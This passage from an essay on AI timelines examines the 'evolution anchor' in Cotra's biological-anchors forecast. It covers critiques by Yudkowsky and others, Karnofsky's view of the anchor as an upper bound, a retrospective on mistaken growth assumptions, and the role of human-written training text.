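The weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% matches the chance she gave to a requirement beyond the evolution anchor. The combined forecast had a median of about 2052 for when someone could afford to train transformative AI. The evolution anchor had little effect on this date. Astral Codex Ten points out that removing every comparison except a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days would barely change the result.

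Cotra has since moved her dates substantially earlier. In 2020 she gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050, as she recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). In that update she raised her probabilities to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

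Her reasons came from AI research. She now thought that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, that developers might be able to do this by training models on short tasks, and that progress had been surprisingly fast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten observes that none of her roughly five revisions simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The revisions also didn't depend on a new estimate of evolution's computation.

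In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The latest median attributed to her is early 2030, in *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of another forecaster's post. That median is for "AI research parity", roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Parity is an earlier milestone than transformative AI, so the difference between 2050 and 2030 overstates how much she has changed her mind.

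### What Moravec predicted

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to *run* a mind, so his dates are not an early failure of evolution-based forecasting, though they are often cited as one. Readers can easily get this mistaken impression from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay by the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky written as an imagined dialogue. In it, a fictional Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would reach the 10^13 operations per second that he thought a brain performs.

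The real Moravec projected in *Mind Children* (1988) that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. But he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038. In his 1998 book, he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots to arrive in the 2020s.

His hardware forecast was too cautious, if anything. Yudkowsky says that supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second in 2008, but the Earth Simulator, which opened in 2002, had a peak speed four times as high. Human-level AI did not follow soon after. This is evidence against forecasts based on the computation needed to run a human-level AI, but it is little evidence against the evolution anchor, which is meant to include the computation needed to find the design.

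Estimates of evolution's computation have often made AI look further away. Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 somebody on the internet added up the computation of all brains before modern humans, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI wasn't coming any time soon. Fourteen years later, a slightly smaller total was the far end of a forecast that many readers found alarmingly early. Over that time, expectations about the growth of computing had changed much more than the biological estimate.

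### Watts and operations

Yudkowsky objects that evolution and engineers use computation too differently for one to be a guide to the other. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People know enough about digestion, nerve cells and computer chips to see that this comparison is useless. He thinks comparing computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use it.

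This is a good argument against treating 10^41 FLOP as the likely requirement, but a weaker one against treating it as an upper limit. Engineers don't know how to build a brain that runs on 20 watts, so they can't assume that 20 watts would be enough. They do know how to run a genetic algorithm, and could in principle use computation much as evolution did, if they had a suitable environment and didn't need extraordinary luck. Computation has also been a better predictor than power of what AI systems can do.

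He also argues that any such total is predictably too high. He writes that knowledge is "a ratchet that usually only turns one way", so people will find methods that need less computation than the one a forecaster has in mind. In his view, rerunning evolution appeals mainly to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and somebody was bound to have a better idea. For readers who insist on biological comparisons, he suggests imagining that the requirement falls over time from the computation evolution used towards the computation needed to run one brain. He roughly estimates that gradient descent had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude.

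Cotra's forecast does allow for better methods, by halving its estimate of the required computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that a steady rate implies researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. But in 2006, networks with a dozen layers mostly failed to train, however much computation researchers used. A halving time can describe how quickly the computation needed for a known ability falls, but it is a poor description of when an ability first becomes possible.

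The two objections are not fully consistent, because a meaningless figure can't also be predictably too high. Yudkowsky has his imagined opponents raise this point and admits that there is "some justice to that". He then separates his claim that the biological estimates provide very little information about dates from his own view of AI, which leads him to expect earlier dates than Cotra's.

New ideas don't necessarily bring the date forward. Ahuja and Schmidt contrast Yudkowsky with Jennifer Lin, who thinks that if human-level AI requires a new paradigm, waiting for it might add well over thirty years. Yudkowsky and Lin agree that a forecast based on existing methods can miss the important event, but they disagree about whether that makes the forecast too early or too late.

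### A limit instead of a best guess

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her forecast, accepts most of the criticisms but still defends the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says transformative AI will almost certainly not come from the brute-force training the forecast describes. He contrasts Cotra's method with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, while hers leaves out things that will obviously matter, such as how hard it is to collect training data for a crucial task.

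He uses it to set limits on reasonable opinion. According to the forecast, by 2060 developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and by 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history performed. He would therefore be surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
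| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

This is a much better use of the evolution anchor because it doesn't require evolution and engineers to work alike, though it still assumes that enough computation will eventually lead to a solution. Karnofsky supports this assumption partly by arguing that if computation were plentiful and something else were holding AI back, people would have strong incentives and several decades to deal with it. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about the AI industry, and his probabilities depend on it at least as much as on animal evolution.

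In the discussion below *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman argues that a forecast should include computation, labour and time, with most of the attention on computation. He says that the computation available for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of people working on it by only a few. He adds that more computation also improves software, because it lets researchers run more experiments and makes methods attractive that would be hopeless on slower machines.

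If he is right, knowledge becomes somewhat more predictable when it depends on experiments that require computation, and Yudkowsky's distinction between a predictable supply of hardware and an unpredictable supply of ideas is too sharp. This supports extrapolating from AI's own record, but it doesn't show that 10^41 is the right endpoint.

The argument continued in 2025, when Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that long timelines like Cotra's had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. A former grantee replied that a median of about thirty years fairly described the organisation's view in 2020, but thought it had made little difference to grants for technical research. People usually prefer to plan for early arrival, because they have more influence if AI does arrive early. The same commenter called forecasts based on computation a poor way to predict AI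 timelines, but better than the other approaches that have been tried.

Another commenter objected that the best available argument can still be a poor one, and that working out a model in detail should barely change anyone's probabilities if the model is very unlikely to describe the world correctly. This objection seems right when the evolution anchor is treated as an estimate. It applies less to Karnofsky's use of the anchor, which only requires the figure to be high enough.

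### The case for a weight of 3%

Hobbhahn reduced the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. His reasons are that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and that AI systems can take in human knowledge and so skip large parts of evolution. In a separate estimate that included his doubts about the whole model, he used 5%.

Both reasons are sound, but the change has little effect on the forecast date. Moving seven percentage points of weight can change the probability of AI by any given year by at most seven points. Hobbhahn's adapted model had a median of 2036 instead of 2052 mainly because he assumed that algorithms improve faster and that AI needs less computation relative to the brain. By December 2023 he thought even the 2032 median of his most aggressive version was too late, and put his own median at 2030 or earlier.

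A lower weight is also compatible with Karnofsky's view of 10^41 as an upper limit. The weight is the chance that the requirement is *near* 10^41, but the limit holds if the requirement is anywhere at or below that number. Hobbhahn lowers the weight because he thinks engineers can do better than evolution, which makes the limit more likely to hold.

### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions behind forecasts of this kind with data from the research group Epoch. The first row of the table comes from dividing the growth of effective compute by the growth from algorithms.

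| Yearly growth factor | Expected | Found by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Better algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra's forecasts of spending growth and the falling price of computation were close, which is impressive because they required foreseeing the rush to build data centres. She did not account for companies training each model for longer. About three quarters of the total error, measured in orders of magnitude per year, came from her forecast of algorithmic progress.

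Cotra had warned that this was the input she had thought about least. Her main source, a 2020 study of image-recognition programs by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not yet for transformative AI. Keeping the 16-month figure would have removed only about 30% of the error in this input. The rest came from assuming that progress on an old, fairly easy task was a good guide to progress at the frontier, where researchers still had more room for improvement.

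One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* thinks the main mistake was ignoring how AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative. Tom Davidson added this effect in 2023, moving the median date from 2053 to 2043. But Astral Codex Ten notes that the effect had barely begun when the retrospective appeared, so it can't explain most of the growth from 2020 to 2025.

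Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a partial vindication, because correcting one or two numbers produces a date that matches current expectations. But those expectations could be wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2045, the corrected forecast will have been further off than Davidson's original 2043.

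The retrospective is more convincing about the method's general assumption. Yudkowsky expected AI to depend on ideas that no measure of effective compute could capture, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. As of early 2026, Astral Codex Ten finds that progress has mostly followed measurable trends, apart from a jump around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. Yudkowsky was nevertheless closer on the date, because he expected AI well before 2050 by one route or another.

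### Where AI stands against the anchor

Companies seldom publish the size of their largest training runs, but if computation has kept growing 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest runs of 2026 use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, so they should be compared with effective compute, which also accounts for improvements in algorithms since then. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, it has reached about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, still eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

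With no more compute than that, AI can already do work that few people can. It has achieved gold-medal results on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that it can often complete very large software projects whose results are easy to check. This falls short of matching people in virtually all domains, but it makes it hard to argue that advanced reasoning requires anything like 10^41 FLOP.

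Forecasts have moved accordingly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Redwood Research's post puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%.

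Forecasts differ, and they depend heavily on how the question is asked. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, while forecasting markets gave even odds by 2030 and the most optimistic AI companies spoke of 2027 or 2028. None of these dates is based on an estimate of what evolution did. The survey is also now old, and AI companies have reasons to sound optimistic.

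### Three readings of the anchor

The upper bound of 10^41 FLOP on the computation required has not been refuted, but it has not been tested either, since only somebody who used that much and still had no human-level AI could refute it. If human-level AI arrives between 2028 and 2030, effective compute will by then be between 5 × 10^31 and 6 × 10^33 FLOP at the growth rate Crox used. The bound will then have been seven to nine orders of magnitude too high, which would make it almost uninformative.

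If human-level AI arrived on the same dates, the evolution anchor would be a very poor estimate of the computation required. The requirement would fall among Cotra's figures for a brain-sized network, which she had given most of the weight. If human-level AI takes much longer, the requirement could still be much higher, so giving the anchor a small weight, like Hobbhahn's 3%, is more sensible than giving it none.

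The evolution anchor was most useful as support for the claim that AI will probably arrive this century. In 2021, many people thought human-level AI was too remote to plan for, and Karnofsky could answer that even a rerun of evolution might be affordable by 2100. But Cotra's ceilings allow about 17 orders of magnitude of growth, and the rerun requires all of it. Adding six more orders of magnitude, the top of Ahuja and Schmidt's range for how lucky evolution on Earth may have been, would put the rerun out of reach this century. So would using Erdil's figure of 10^45 FLOP.

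The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly complained that the conclusion comes mostly from the assumed trend, because almost any computing requirement, however absurd, becomes affordable if computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that working out their consequences is useful. That is a fair defense of Cotra's forecast as a whole, but on the evolution anchor, whether AI arrives this century depends on the ceilings, which were rough guesses.

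Existing AI systems now give forecasters better reasons to expect human-level AI this century than comparisons with evolution do. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt already thought that Cotra's forecast had become less important since its publication, because people could extrapolate from the growing abilities of real systems and no longer needed such a naive starting point.

### What human writing is worth

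Today's models need relatively little training computation in large part because they learn from human writing, which evolved brains produced. Because it starts with some of evolution's results, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP of training has not repeated evolution's work with a hundred-trillionth of the computation.

A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits through the senses in thirty years, and that everyone who has ever lived took in about 10^26 bits in total. By the same estimate, humanity's accumulated writing, a carefully selected summary of that experience, comes to only about 10^12 bits.

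The computation in all human thought can be estimated in a similar way. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, and roughly 10^11 people have ever lived, so the total is something like 10^35 FLOP. Adding all of it to a language model's training compute would multiply that compute by a hundred million and still leave it a million times below the evolution anchor. But those people were born with brains that evolution had already produced, and including the computation attributed to evolution brings the total back to 10^41 FLOP.

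For predicting a date, this debt is mostly irrelevant, because developers already have the text.

It would become relevant again if the text ran out, or if human-level AI needed abilities that people never wrote down. In 2022, another commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* worried that there were only about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, while Cotra's median model needed 22 trillion pieces of data. That count looked too low two years later, when Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Developers have also started training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which lets a model learn from its own attempts.

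AI can learn by trial and error without any human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. But the rules of Go provide a perfect test of who won that takes almost no computation, and a proof checker does the same for mathematics. For abilities that lack such a test and that people have not described in writing, developers would need much more trial and error, which would move the computation they use some way back towards the amount evolution used.
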